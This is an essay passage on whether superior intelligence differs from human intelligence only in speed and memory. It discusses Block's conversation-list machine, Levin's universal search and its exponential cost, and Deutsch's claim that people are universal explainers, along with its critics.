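Two systems may give the same outputs but produce them in very different ways. The philosopher Ned Block gave an extreme example in his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, which opposes the view that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. By "intelligence" he means being able to think at all, not being cleverer than somebody else.

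Block imagines a team of programmers who list every conversation that two parties could type in an hour and in which one party's replies are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might decide to answer as his Aunt Bertha would. The machine then works as follows:

1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
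3. The judge types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence.

It continues like this until the hour is up. The machine always replies sensibly, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and put it on the list.

A person could also operate the list by hand, and if somebody had listed Einstein's answers, the person could look them up and give them. Block mentions a simpler way to borrow ability, in which a man called Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Each grandmaster faces brilliant play, but Jones read about the method in a comic book, and his games are no evidence that he is good at chess.

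The list would be enormous. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations of a hundred sentences each. He replies that his argument only requires the machine to be logically possible, even if no one could build it. Defenders of the reduction argument can't easily object, since their person with paper also has unlimited memory. The size still matters in practice, because it grows exponentially with the length of the conversation.

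Block says that the whole point of his machine is to substitute memory for intelligence. The memory stores the results of good thinking that has already happened, though someone who thinks quality is only speed and memory might welcome Block's remark as a sign that enough memory can replace any amount of thinking. Somebody has to fill in the machine's list of replies. Aunt Bertha's replies require only programmers who know how she talks, but a superior mind's replies require either that mind or something else that can work out what it would say. (Block notes that a cosmic accident could also produce the list, but nobody can plan on one.)

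The computer scientist Allen Newell and the economist Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avoid an exponential explosion of search. Daniel Dennett accordingly suggested to Block that a system is intelligent if it replies sensibly *and* avoids such an explosion. Block answered that this gives up the view he was attacking, because intelligence would then depend partly on what happens inside the system, and two systems with equal outputs could differ in intelligence.

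Block doesn't go as far as Searle. He thinks that some systems that run on symbols, or on little men following rules, are intelligent, provided the causal relations among their states mirror those among our mental states. He is more doubtful about a computer that calculates what each of a person's neurons will do. He says it is "arguably" not thinking, but admits he has no space for a full argument. The same doubt presumably applies to Einstein's book. But the book is a much better candidate for a mind than the list of conversations, even though nobody could tell the two apart by an hour of their answers.

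### When only the outputs matter

The best reply for the reduction argument is that understanding doesn't matter if we care only about results. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, quotes a definition of AI by Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, as the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. Rapaport adds that a computer programmed to write music in the style of Bach really writes music, good or bad, rather than merely simulating it. Similarly, a proof that a clerk copies out without understanding it is still a proof, and an effective drug still cures patients even if nobody in the room knows any chemistry.

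This reply is right for someone who wants the proof or the drug. It is also right about a contest between rivals, where a good plan can win no matter who understood it. Bostrom cares about what systems can achieve, so he can't dismiss a result because the person who wrote it down was only following rules. In each case, though, the person must already have the program and finish running it in time.

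Even then, the result is only within the person's indirect reach. Bostrom's claim about quality concerns direct reach, so outputs that a person obtains by running a better mind don't count against it.

The distinction also matters for predicting what the person will do without the program. Jones will lose to an ordinary club player as soon as he has no grandmaster to copy. It matters, too, for deciding whether to trust an answer. A reader who consults Einstein's book about whether a device is safe to build can check every step of the arithmetic, but this only confirms that Einstein would have given that answer. To judge whether Einstein was right, the reader needs their own knowledge of physics, or an experiment.

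## Executing a known procedure and finding the right one

Without Einstein's book, the reader would have to find a program that gives Einstein's answers, and being able to execute any program would not help them find it.

Participants in *Superintelligence 5* made this objection when the organiser asked whether note 14 leaves any difference between quality and speed. One imagined receiving a universal Turing machine from a Dark Lord, far faster than any computer our physics seems to allow, and giving it to a monkey. The monkey would have a fairly good idea of what it wanted, such as unlimited bananas, but no idea how to use the machine to get it. The participant thought he would do better, since he could think of some interesting uses for a powerful computer, but his own mental limits would still affect his choice of which algorithms to run.

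The man and the monkey have the same machine, with the same speed and memory, but get very different results. Another participant distinguished more generally between agents that could do any intellectual task if they carried out the right procedure and agents that can work out for themselves which procedure to carry out.

Someone else in the discussion described working out a procedure as a kind of design. The designer sets a goal, defines a space of alternatives, searches it "hopefully with some big shortcuts", then tests and revises the result. People fail at this repeatedly, but they have succeeded often enough to build civilisations. The shortcuts matter more when the space is larger.

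### The library of all programs

*Monstret i Turings bibliotek* ("The Monster in the Library of Turing"), a computer scientist's review of Bostrom's book (Husfeldt, 2015), describes the space of all possible computer programs as a library. The idea comes from a Jorge Luis Borges story about a library of every possible 410-page book. Almost all the books are gibberish, but one contains *Hamlet*, and about a million others contain *Hamlet* with a single misprint.

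Husfeldt accepts that one of these programs would answer questions as Einstein did, and that another is far superior to any human brain. If none were superior, Einstein's brain would be about the best problem-solver that logic permits, and evolution seems unlikely to have reached that limit in a few million generations. So he agrees with Bostrom that there is a superintelligence among these programs, but he doubts that anyone will find it.

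Husfeldt shows how hopeless it would be for a computer to search the whole library, using the example of a program that merely prints "Hello, world!". The program has 23 characters, from an alphabet of 128. A computer that had examined a billion programs a second since the Big Bang would not yet have got through all the programs of 13 characters, and getting through those of 23 would take nearly 7 × 10²¹ times the age of the universe. This estimate leaves out the work of running each program and recognising the right output.

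The mathematician Olle Häggström replied in *The libraries of Babel, Mendel and Turing* (2015). He agrees that exhaustive search is hopeless, but he thinks the library has a structure that searchers can use. He argues that if useful programs were scattered among useless ones without any pattern, people could never write them. Evolution found the human brain in a similarly vast space of DNA sequences by making small changes and keeping those that worked. People can imitate that method and also use their intelligence to make "clever macro-moves".

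A small change to Husfeldt's example shows how much structure can shorten a search. Suppose after each attempt somebody tells the searcher how many of the 23 characters are right. The searcher can then change one character at a time and keep every improvement. This takes at most 2,921 changes (127 alternatives for each of 23 positions), compared with almost 3 × 10⁴⁸ programs in an exhaustive search.

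Husfeldt accepts that evolution followed such a path to Einstein's brain, but he says we don't know how to recognise it or follow it efficiently. He thought machine learning was an unlikely route. A commenter on Häggström's post replied that researchers were turning to machine learning because it worked better. Husfeldt's forecast looks much weaker now than it did in 2015, because machine learning has since produced language models.

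Copying an existing program avoids the search. Häggström thinks that modeling a human brain on a computer would be mostly copying, since the work should grow roughly in proportion to the size of the brain. But another commenter pointed out that copying could produce a superior mind only if one already existed.

### Levin's universal search

The best reply to this is that a program can also do the searching. The mathematician Leonid Levin published the idea in a two-page note, *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973). He stated that every problem of a certain broad type has an algorithm that is at most a constant factor slower than any other, apart from a small amount of extra time. Levin recalls in *Hardness of Search Problems* that the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov found this result too abstract and straightforward to publish, and agreed to support it only if Levin included some other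 results that interested Kolmogorov more.

Levin's method applies to problems whose solutions are easy to check, however hard they are to find. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 89 and 97 work by multiplying them. Similarly, a person or a machine can check a formal proof line by line without being able to discover it.

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, explains how the search works. In outline:

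1. Write every possible program as a string of 0s and 1s, in a code where no program is the beginning of another.
2. Run all the programs side by side, giving each program of *L* bits a share 2⁻ᴸ of the total time. A 3-bit program gets an eighth of the time and a 10-bit program about a thousandth.
3. Whenever a program produces an answer, check it.
4. Stop at the first answer that passes.

The code in step 1 ensures that the shares never add up to more than the whole. Running infinitely many programs "side by side" means that they take turns. In one simple version, the first program runs on every second step, the second program on every second step that remains, and so on, which gives the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. If the fourth program needs a hundred steps to find and verify an answer, it gets steps 8, 24, 40 and so on, and finishes at step 1,592. A clerk could follow this schedule without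 knowing which programs were any good.

Now suppose that the best program for a problem has *L* bits and needs time *t* to find and verify an answer. It gets a share 2⁻ᴸ of the total time, so the whole search takes at most

2ᴸ × *t*

and will take less if another program succeeds sooner. The factor 2ᴸ depends on the length of the best program but not on the particular question. If the best method of factoring has *L* bits, the search will factor any number in at most 2ᴸ times as long as that method takes, however large the number is.

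This result greatly strengthens the reduction argument, which seemed to need somebody to supply a different program for each task. One short procedure, which a person could learn in an afternoon, is enough for all problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. With unlimited time and paper, Bostrom's person with an IQ of 85 would eventually use it to prove any theorem that a Fields medallist can prove.

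The result also applies to whole minds. If a superior mind is a program of *L* bits, the search includes that program, so a searcher with a speed-up of 2ᴸ would do at least as well as that mind on every task with a quick check. This nearly passes the uniform speed-up test, which requires the same ratio for every task. It falls short because 2ᴸ is only an upper limit on the speed-up needed. With that speed-up, the searcher would finish tasks that a very short program can do much sooner than the superior mind would.

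### The price of each bit

But the factor doubles with every extra bit in the program. A program of 1,000 bits is only 142 characters in Husfeldt's alphabet, or about two lines of print, yet its factor is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹.

Lloyd (2002), in *Computational capacity of the universe*, used the speed of light, the constants of quantum theory and gravitation, and the age of the universe to estimate that the universe can have performed no more than 10¹²⁰ elementary operations since it began. Even if the 1,000-bit program needed only one step to find and verify its answer, Levin's bound would be about 10¹⁸¹ times that number. *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation* gives a 2007 figure of some 10³⁰ operations for all man-made computers.

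The table gives the longest program that a universal search could be sure of reaching with different amounts of computing, on the generous assumption that the program needs only one step.

| Searcher | Operations | Longest program in bits | In Husfeldt's characters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person, one step a second for 80 years | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 31 | 4 |
| A computer, a billion steps a second since the Big Bang | 4 × 10²⁶ | 88 | 12 |
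| All man-made computers up to 2007 | 10³⁰ | 99 | 14 |
| The universe since it began | 10¹²⁰ | 398 | 56 |

Better hardware hardly changes these limits, because ten times as many operations add only a little over three bits to the length of program a search can cover. The exact lengths depend on the programming language, and a search would get further in a language with short names for useful things. But a program for a superior mind could well run to megabytes, and one megabyte is 8 million bits.

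A mathematician commenting on Häggström's post was more hopeful, arguing that everyone can in principle follow every mathematical result. To the commenter, this suggested that "a rather short program" could serve as the core of a reasoning system, with other abilities added in layers. That may be right, but the core would have to be shorter than 400 bits for Levin's method to be guaranteed to find it using all the computing capacity of the universe.

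Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, asked whether a cleverer universal search could replace the exponential slowdown with one that grows only polynomially with the length of the program, for example as its square or cube. This is doubtful because, for every puzzle with a solution, there is a program that just prints the solution and is hardly longer than the solution itself. A search with only a polynomial slowdown would reach that program fairly quickly. Every answer that is short and quick to check would then also be quick to find, which most computer scientists believe to be false.

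Hutter found a different improvement, which replaces much of the multiplying factor with a fixed amount of time added once. His algorithm needs an exact specification of the problem. It spends 10% of its time listing all possible proofs and looking for any that show that a certain program meets the specification within a certain time. It spends another 10% calculating those time limits for the question at hand, and the remaining 80% running whichever proven program currently has the lowest limit.

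In the long run, this algorithm takes at most about five times as long as the fastest program whose correctness and speed somebody could prove, provided the time limits are quick to calculate. But it first has to find the proof, and for a proof of *P* bits the time this takes is 40 × 2ᴾ⁺¹ multiplied by an amount that grows with the square of *P*. For a proof of 1,000 bits, the first factor alone is nearly 10³⁰³. Hutter calls his bounds on this extra time "tremendous", though he notes that other researchers had solved some rather difficult machine-learning problems with versions of Levin's search, which has a similar drawback.

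### Tasks without a quick check

Hutter's algorithm does not need to check each answer, because the program that produced the answer has already been proved correct. It therefore works for some problems that don't suit Levin's search, such as multiplying large tables of numbers, where checking an answer could take as long as calculating it. But somebody still has to state exactly what counts as a solution, and Hutter writes that his theorem "does not help at all" with poorly specified problems.

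Levin's search needs a quick and reliable check. The factor 2ᴸ multiplies the time for checking as well as the time for computing, so a slow check makes the search impractical. For example, if it takes ten years to learn whether a research question was worth asking, finding even a 10-bit program for choosing questions could take up to 10,240 years.

Reliability matters because the search produces so many wrong answers. Suppose a referee accepts only one bad proof in a billion, which is much better than any human referee could manage. A search that reaches programs of 100 bits has about 10³⁰ to try. If even a tiny fraction of these print something that looks like a proof, the search will almost certainly stop at a bad one. Repeated sampling by language models has the same weakness. A mechanical proof checker avoids the problem, but few tasks outside mathematics and programming have anything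 like one.

A general can't test a million strategies against the same enemy, because the first attempt changes the situation and the enemy learns from it. A simulation would allow more attempts, but the search would find the plan that does best in the simulation, and somebody would still have to judge whether the real enemy would behave the same way.

Levin's search can solve even Bostrom's hardest problems, where nobody can verify the intermediate steps, if the finished answer can be checked. But without feedback on partial progress, such as how many characters are right, the search may take close to the full exponential time.

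New scientific concepts are a harder case. Levin counts finding "short fast programs generating a given string" among the problems whose solutions are easy to verify. Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of the mathematical theory of prediction, had proposed that among programs that fit the known data, shorter ones are more likely to predict new data correctly. So a defender of the reduction argument could say that Einstein's task was to find a short, fast program that reproduced the astronomers' records. A clerk who knew no physics could check the program's output against the records and count the program's bits.

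This is a good answer for prediction, but somebody must first decide which records matter, how to write them down and how closely the program has to match them. The shortest program that fits may still fail on new observations. Even if it predicts every planet's position correctly, its user may not be able to learn from it that gravity is the curvature of space and time. Finding a concept that people can use in their own thinking is a further task, and nobody has a mechanical way to check whether it has been done.

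Where there is no independent check, people have to rely on their own judgement, which is part of what separates a better mind from a worse one. If the hacks in Bostrom's office building searched through every possible novel, they would stop at the first one they took for a masterpiece. More time would let them read more novels, but they would still choose by the same taste. They could search for a better judge of novels, but they would then need a way to check the judges.

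Evolution found working designs without anyone's judgement because survival tested them. That search took hundreds of millions of years, even with a vast number of animals testing different designs at once.

In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) extend Levin's result from Turing machines to systems built on language models. Like Levin's result, their theory assumes that a checker or a measure of success is available. They acknowledge that this is narrow, and leave out the case where the system must also learn what counts as success.

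### Search heuristics as the substance of quality

For problems whose solutions can be checked quickly and reliably, discovery does reduce to time in principle. Levin measures how hard a solution is to find by adding the length in bits of a program that produces it to the base-2 logarithm of the program's running time. An extra bit of length therefore adds as much difficulty as a doubling of the running time. A 40-bit program that runs for one second is as hard to find as a 30-bit program that runs for about 17 minutes.

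A little insight can shorten a search as much as an enormous increase in speed. Suppose two minds both use Levin's search but think in different languages, so that the same idea takes 1,000 bits in one and 980 in the other. Because each extra bit doubles the bound on search time, the second mind's bound is about a million times lower. Its advantage comes from a better sense of what to try first and requires no extra speed or memory. Such rules of thumb about where to look, called heuristics, are most of what a better mind contributes to a search.

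In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, Levin (2022) questions the usual assumption that the constant factor must be huge. Human brains evolved for jumping in trees, not for writing mathematics, yet people have proved Fermat's Last Theorem. He infers that we must have "quite efficient and quite universal guessing algorithms built-in". People also largely agree about which ideas are neat and which are cumbersome, and he takes this as a sign that our brains describe things in a language that wastes few bits.

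Levin admits that this is just a feeling. He poses as an open question whether some algorithm for these search problems is so good that no other could beat it by a factor of ten, even on a selected infinite set of cases. If people had something close to such an algorithm, a superior mind would have little room to search better than we do, and Bostrom's claim would be hard to defend for problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. But human success is weak evidence that we do. It shows that our guesses are good for the theorems we have proved, which we would expect even if they were hopeless for many others.

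A solver can improve its guesses by learning. Achille and Soatto credit Solomonoff with observing that experience shortens the programs a solver needs, because new solutions can reuse parts of old ones. They prove that the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up from past data equals the information the data share with the solution. If a solution takes 1,000 bits to describe and a solver has already learned 980 of them from earlier problems, the other 20 leave only about a million possibilities to try.

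Achille and Soatto also warn that a system with unlimited computing power would have no need to learn. It could prove theorems by going through all possible proofs, without studying mathematics, and it would score perfectly on any test that ignored time. They call such a system a savant and argue for measuring intelligence by successes per unit of time or computing. By that standard, a mind that relies on universal search would rank near the bottom of all minds that get every answer right.

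The reduction argument's fourth premise is about how much memory two minds have, so it doesn't cover differences in what they have learned. A defender of the argument could reply that what a solver has learned is a kind of memory, since the person with paper could write it all down. But two notebooks of the same size can contain good advice about what to try first or gibberish. If the advice is worth 1,000 bits, the owner of the gibberish would need up to 10³⁰¹ times as long to find a solution.

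## Deutsch's claim that people can understand anything

Levin's search finds answers by trying every program in turn, without understanding any of them. The British physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, holds that people instead guess at explanations, criticise their guesses and keep those that survive. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that this way of thinking has no built-in limit, so people can understand anything that any being could understand. He calls beings with this ability universal explainers. If he is right, Egan's reader with a very large notebook could understand the aliens, and a quality superintelligence would reach the same explanations as people, only sooner.

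### Computing and explaining

Deutsch's argument has two steps, and the first is about hardware. In the interview *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why machines would never be fundamentally more intelligent than people. Deutsch answered that brains are Turing complete, so nothing limits the programs they can run "apart from speed and memory capacity". He admits that these limits are real. Some versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, would take us longer than the age of the universe to solve. But he thinks every mind has limits of this kind and no others. In *The Deutsch Files II* (2024), he told the investor Naval Ravikant that aliens could have faster computers with more memory, "but that's it".

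The second step is about explanations. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a conversation published by the podcaster Joseph Walker, Deutsch told the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker that a universal machine mainly lacks the knowledge needed to program it for a task. He thinks people create knowledge by conjecture and criticism, an account he takes from the philosopher Karl Popper.

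In this account, people begin with a problem, which is a clash between ideas. In the nineteenth century, astronomers' records of Mercury's orbit clashed with Newton's theory of gravity. Some people guessed that an undiscovered planet was pulling on Mercury. Astronomers could criticise this guess by looking for the planet where Newton's theory implied it had to be. They gradually ruled it out, and Einstein's general relativity was the only good explanation left.

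Deutsch calls an explanation good if it is hard to vary, meaning that changing its details would spoil it. The Greek myth that winter comes because the goddess Persephone has to return to the underworld is easy to vary, since a different story about different gods would explain winter equally well.

Criticism lets people discard whole families of ideas at once, which a blind search over programs can't do. But people can only criticize guesses that somebody has already made, and Deutsch doesn't claim to know how people make good ones. In his essay *Creative blocks*, he writes that what distinguishes human brains "cannot be specified" in the way other attributes of programs can. The first step of his argument depends on a theorem of Turing's and the assumption that brains are physical systems a computer could simulate, while the second depends on an ability that nobody yet understands.

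### The jump to universality

Deutsch explains why this ability should be unlimited by comparing it with other systems that improved gradually and then suddenly became able to do everything of a certain kind. He calls this a jump to universality. In Roman numerals, the largest ordinary symbol is M, for 1,000, so writing a million takes a thousand Ms or a new symbol. In our system, a digit's place determines its value, so ten symbols and one rule are enough for every whole number. Whoever adopted the rule may only have wanted to keep accounts more easily. Computers made a similar jump. Deutsch told Pinker that washing machines once had circuits that could only run washing machines, but now contain universal computers, because programming a general chip is cheaper than designing a special one.

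Deutsch thinks our ancestors' minds made such a jump, and he gave his best guess at how it happened in a 2021 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen. Apes pass on some behaviours, which he calls memes, by copying one another's movements. Gorillas take months to learn a complicated way of opening a difficult kind of nut, and the primatologist Richard Byrne found that they don't seem to know what each movement is for. For example, a gorilla with a disabled thumb keeps making a movement that its injury has made useless.

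But copying movements works only for simple behaviour. To pick up a complex meme, a learner has to watch someone and guess what they are trying to do. Deutsch suggests that as memes became more valuable, our ancestors became better at guessing, until they could create explanations. For tens or hundreds of thousands of years, they used this ability only to learn memes.

This is a plausible account of how explanation began, but it doesn't show that explanation has no limit. Deutsch says in the book that there could conceivably be several levels of universality between a thinking machine and a universal explainer. He knows of no plausible argument for separate levels, so he "tentatively" assumes there are none. He also guesses that any machine that can really think will be a person, with the same range as other people.

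Deutsch told Patel that somebody could probably put a human mind into an ape's brain by rewiring it neuron by neuron, even though an ape has far less memory. So in his view apes and people differ mainly in their programs, and speeding up an ape's thinking would not make it human. *Creative blocks* calls the human ability "qualitatively different" from everything else that physical systems do. Bostrom and Deutsch therefore agree that minds have differed in quality at least once, but Deutsch rejects Bostrom's suggestion that other minds could surpass ours in the same way.

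### Whether explanation is universal

The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, an online discussion that quotes Deutsch's book at length, includes his reply. If Rees means that we lack speed and memory, Deutsch argues, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper always have. If Rees means that we lack something else, he is claiming that the world is not explicable. Deutsch calls that "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural" and no better than believing in myths such as Persephone's.

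The second half of this answer doesn't work. Rees could reply that the world can be explained, but not by us. Quantum theory was true, and wasn't supernatural, when apes were the most intelligent animals on Earth. Deutsch told Cowen that whatever lay beyond such a barrier would still affect us, so it would be as if Zeus had decided it. But atoms affect chimpanzees too, and atoms aren't supernatural. The comparison with the supernatural adds nothing to his real answer, which has to be that chimpanzees explain nothing, whereas we have made the jump and can explain everything.

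Being able to run every program doesn't imply being able to explain everything. Rule 110 can run every program, but it explains nothing. A participant in the online discussion said that with unlimited time and an infinite notebook he could probably calculate A(5,5), a value of the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that even A(4,2) has 19,729 digits. He would still have no way of fitting the result into his picture of the world.

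A defender of Deutsch who writes as alanf replied that Deutsch never equates the two, since he wouldn't discuss levels of universality above ordinary computing if he thought that computing was enough. This is a fair reading of the book, but it means that the universality of computers doesn't support the claim that people can understand anything. Another comment pointed out that we can't check that claim by looking for things no human can think of, because no human could think of them, and at most we would notice that we were confused.

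The comparison with number systems doesn't show that people can understand anything, because a system is universal only for a certain range of tasks. Our numerals can express every whole number, for example, but nobody will ever finish writing the square root of 2 in them. Turing could prove that one machine can do the work of all the others because he had defined those machines exactly. Nobody has defined explanation precisely enough to prove anything similar about it, so the claim that people are universal explainers is a conjecture.

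### Finite brains with fixed wiring

Other critics doubt that brains are even universal computers. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) calls Deutsch's argument a category mistake that confuses theoretical universality with actual performance. By the same reasoning, all Turing-complete computers would be equally capable, although they differ greatly in speed and memory.

Deutsch's answer to the point about memory, which he gave to Pinker, is that his own computer behaves exactly like a universal Turing machine as long as it doesn't reach its limits. A participant in the online discussion added that people can make more memory when they need it. This is correct but limited, and Deutsch has never denied that speed and memory differ.

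The harder objection is that nobody can wipe a brain and load a different program, the way they can with a laptop. If some of our ways of thinking are permanently built in, extra paper to write on won't help. Critics cite the innate grammar that the linguist Noam Chomsky attributes to people, and the categories through which Immanuel Kant thought we must perceive the world.

History partly supports Deutsch. Kant believed that people have to perceive space as Euclid described it, but physicists later learned to reason about curved space, which general relativity depends on. People can therefore reason their way past at least some of their built-in habits. But this example is a success, and there may be other built-in habits that nobody has tried to get past because nobody has noticed them.

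### Patel's challenges

Patel asked whether everyone can explain whatever the most intelligent people can. By his account, between 21% and 24% of Americans fall into the lowest level of the National Adult Literacy Survey and can't find the expiry date on a driving licence. He said that if these people couldn't have created the theory of quantum computing, Deutsch's thesis seems to fail.

Deutsch answered that brain damage can limit people, but that a problem affecting 24% of the population must be in the software. He compared it to learning a language. Brett Hall, a podcaster who defends Deutsch's ideas, would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. When some of Deutsch's relatives had to emigrate, they quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. In his view, people who can't read a driving licence belong in effect to a different culture, and they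 could learn ours if they were motivated in the way his relatives were.

Patel found it odd that people would choose lower pay and worse test results, both of which we would expect if they were less able. Deutsch replied that calling some jobs "cognitively demanding" assumes the conclusion. He has a point about the survey, since a literacy score depends partly on schooling and on knowing English. But his comparison with Mandarin is weak, because Hall can confirm that other adults with ordinary brains have learned Mandarin, while nobody has shown that adults in the lowest literacy group can learn to do original physics.

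Patel then turned to heredity. The IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families correlate at about 0.8, which he said is as close as one person's scores on two different days. Skull size also correlates with IQ, at about 0.3. Deutsch replied that correlations are everywhere. He suggested that IQ might depend on how well adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half, in some sense of "well" that nobody has identified yet. Parents might unconsciously respond to some feature that identical twins share. Patel pointed out that this requires a feature that researchers have never found but that parents in different families reliably react to.

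This is a bad explanation by Deutsch's own standard, because he could substitute any other age range or unknown feature and it would fit the twins equally well. But he is right that "it's the hardware" doesn't explain much either until somebody describes what the hardware does.

Deutsch may not have needed this defence. When Walker asked him whether the heritability of IQ would limit universal explainers, he answered, "It would if it was true." But Pinker then explained that heritability measures how much of the variation within a group of people is due to genetic differences. It doesn't measure how much any one of them could learn. Genes might affect IQ indirectly, for instance by making some children more likely to spend their time in libraries. Deutsch told Patel that genes can supply software as well as hardware, and that people can change inherited software. The twin studies are evidence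 about why people differ now, but they don't show whether somebody with a low score would eventually understand quantum computing if they kept studying it.

Even if this defence is right and everyone can understand everything eventually, some people may take much longer than others. According to *Computational and Explanatory Universality (IQ part 2)*, a podcast episode on Patel's later essay against Deutsch, Hall believes that explanatory universality implies "equal intellectual capacity". That follows only if capacity means what someone could understand in unlimited time.

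In a conversation with Deutsch, Cowen said he was sure he would never understand the distribution of prime numbers. Deutsch replied that nobody understands anything fully, and that he meant only that there is no point beyond which we can't go. But two people can both keep improving forever while one stays far ahead. Bostrom's example was a person with an IQ of 85 who, in practice, would never develop general relativity. Bostrom's claim still holds if that person would need a different upbringing, different interests and several lifetimes to do it.

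### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn has the most developed argument that human understanding has a fixed limit. In a 1989 article on the mind-body problem, he called a mind M cognitively closed to a property P if "the concept-forming procedures at M's disposal cannot extend to a grasp of P". A dog, for example, is closed to the properties of electrons. McGinn thinks people are closed to the property that links brains to consciousness, and probably also to the solutions of old problems such as free will.

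Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, set out what this claim requires:

- The obstacle must be in the mind. We can't see past the edge of the visible universe, but neither could anyone else standing here.
- The obstacle must be one of principle. Chomsky distinguishes problems, which we haven't solved but could, from mysteries, which creatures like us could never solve. Running out of time or money doesn't make something a mystery.
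- The obstacle must be complete, so that we could never produce the true theory at all.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor defended a similar view, which he called epistemic boundedness. None of these writers thinks the answers are supernatural. McGinn calls his position transcendental naturalism because he believes that consciousness has an ordinary scientific explanation that our minds can't reach. Deutsch's charge about Zeus therefore doesn't apply to him.

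McGinn also suggests a reason for the limit, and Deutsch demands such a reason from anyone who calls something impossible. McGinn thinks people understand a thing by dividing it into simple elements and finding the laws by which they combine. We can understand a wall in terms of bricks, but he doubts that we could ever understand a conscious state as a combination of brain cells.

Vlerick and Boudry reply that McGinn confuses two kinds of closure. A mind is representationally closed to something if it can never produce the true theory of it, and psychologically closed if it can never grasp that theory intuitively. McGinn's evidence is that consciousness bewilders us, and he writes that making sense of it is "numbingly difficult". This is evidence of psychological closure at most, and people might still be able to produce the true theory without ever grasping it intuitively.

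People can work out facts about a shape without picturing it. Nobody can picture a four-dimensional cube, but anyone can describe its corners as the 16 strings of four 0s and 1s, from 0000 to 1111. Two corners share an edge if their strings differ in exactly one place, so each corner has four neighbours and the cube has 32 edges.

The distinction weakens McGinn's argument, but it doesn't show that we can find the true theory of consciousness. It also doesn't establish Deutsch's claim that people can *understand* everything. He told Cowen that understanding always involves an explanation. If we could write down the correct theory of consciousness but never see why it was true, then, like the reader of Einstein's book, we would not understand it.

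Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science*, extend the reply by considering what people can do with tools. They distinguish representational access, the ability to develop accurate scientific theories, from imaginative understanding, an immediate and intuitive sense of what the theories mean. In The Conversation's *Human intelligence*, Boudry points out that we can't sense ultraviolet light, X-rays or gravitational waves, but we have built instruments that detect them. He writes that whether our brains can answer every question depends on whether we mean brains alone or brains with tools.

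Boudry and his co-authors argue in *The end of science* that people can combine these aids without a fixed limit. They conclude that anyone who calls something a mystery should have to show that no possible combination would bring us closer to solving it.

Nobody could meet that demand. Just 20 tools can be combined in over a million ways, and people keep inventing more tools. But the number of combinations is a problem for optimists too, since they have to find the one that works. Failing to prove that a problem is insoluble doesn't show that anyone can solve it. The demand is reasonable as advice to scientists, who would be foolish to give up on explaining consciousness because of McGinn's argument. As an answer to Bostrom, it mostly shifts the discussion from minds alone to minds with tools.

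### Adding hardware to a mind

Deutsch relies on tools in the same way. He told Patel that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, we can use the same technology to make our own thinking just as fast. He applies the same argument to special abilities. Suppose that love depends on a certain part of the brain, and somebody is born without it. That part communicates with the rest of the brain through electrical signals and chemicals, so an artificial device could calculate which signals to send and do the same job, allowing the person to feel love. Deutsch would say the same about a part that produced mathematical insight.

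This may well be possible, but the device supplies more than speed and memory. A faster chip, or one with more storage, wouldn't help unless it ran the right program. Somebody would have to work out what the missing part does, and for an ability that no human has ever had, there would be no working example to copy. Bostrom suggested that a new set of mental modules could make us superintelligent. Deutsch's device is such a module, so his example describes how a mind could come to differ in quality and gives no reason to think such differences don't exist.

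Deutsch claims that people can match any mind in principle if they can add whatever hardware they need. This is a claim about people's indirect reach, which Bostrom already accepts is equal to a superintelligence's if people can eventually build one. Bostrom claims only that an ordinary mind can't match a better one directly and in practice, so both claims can be true.

One could object that a person with a device in their head is still the same person, so the device's abilities are part of their direct reach. A participant in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* partly agreed. He said that if the new hardware worked seamlessly with his brain, he would come to regard it as part of his mind, and in that sense he could one day understand anything. But he couldn't go back and explain it to his present self, just as he couldn't have explained to his kindergarten self how group theory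 applies to the physics of semiconductors. The change from the unaided person to the improved one is what Bostrom means by quality, whether or not they count as the same person.

Bostrom and Deutsch still disagree about people without new hardware. Deutsch thinks such a person could learn any explanation from a good enough teacher, given sufficient time, paper and interest. Bostrom suspects that some concepts are too deep or too complicated for present-day people to use effectively, even if someone else provides them.

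### Evidence for and against universal explainers

Patel asked what could falsify the claim that people can solve every interesting problem. Deutsch said that it is a philosophical theory, so no experiment could prove it wrong. He defends it by criticising the alternatives. Anyone could call anything impossible, he argued, but a serious claim of this kind needs an explanation. Mathematicians have such an explanation when they prove that a statement is undecidable, meaning that no proof settles it either way. He argued that even undecidability wouldn't stop us from understanding physics. If a law of nature contained an undecidable function, we could write the function into the law and study its properties, though we couldn't always calculate its value.

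*The Structural Problems in David Deutsch's Framework and Brett Hall's Defense* accuses Hall of falling back on unfalsifiable claims when critics challenge him. The complaint is partly fair because Deutsch and Hall also draw conclusions about apes, literacy and future machines, and evidence can count against those conclusions.

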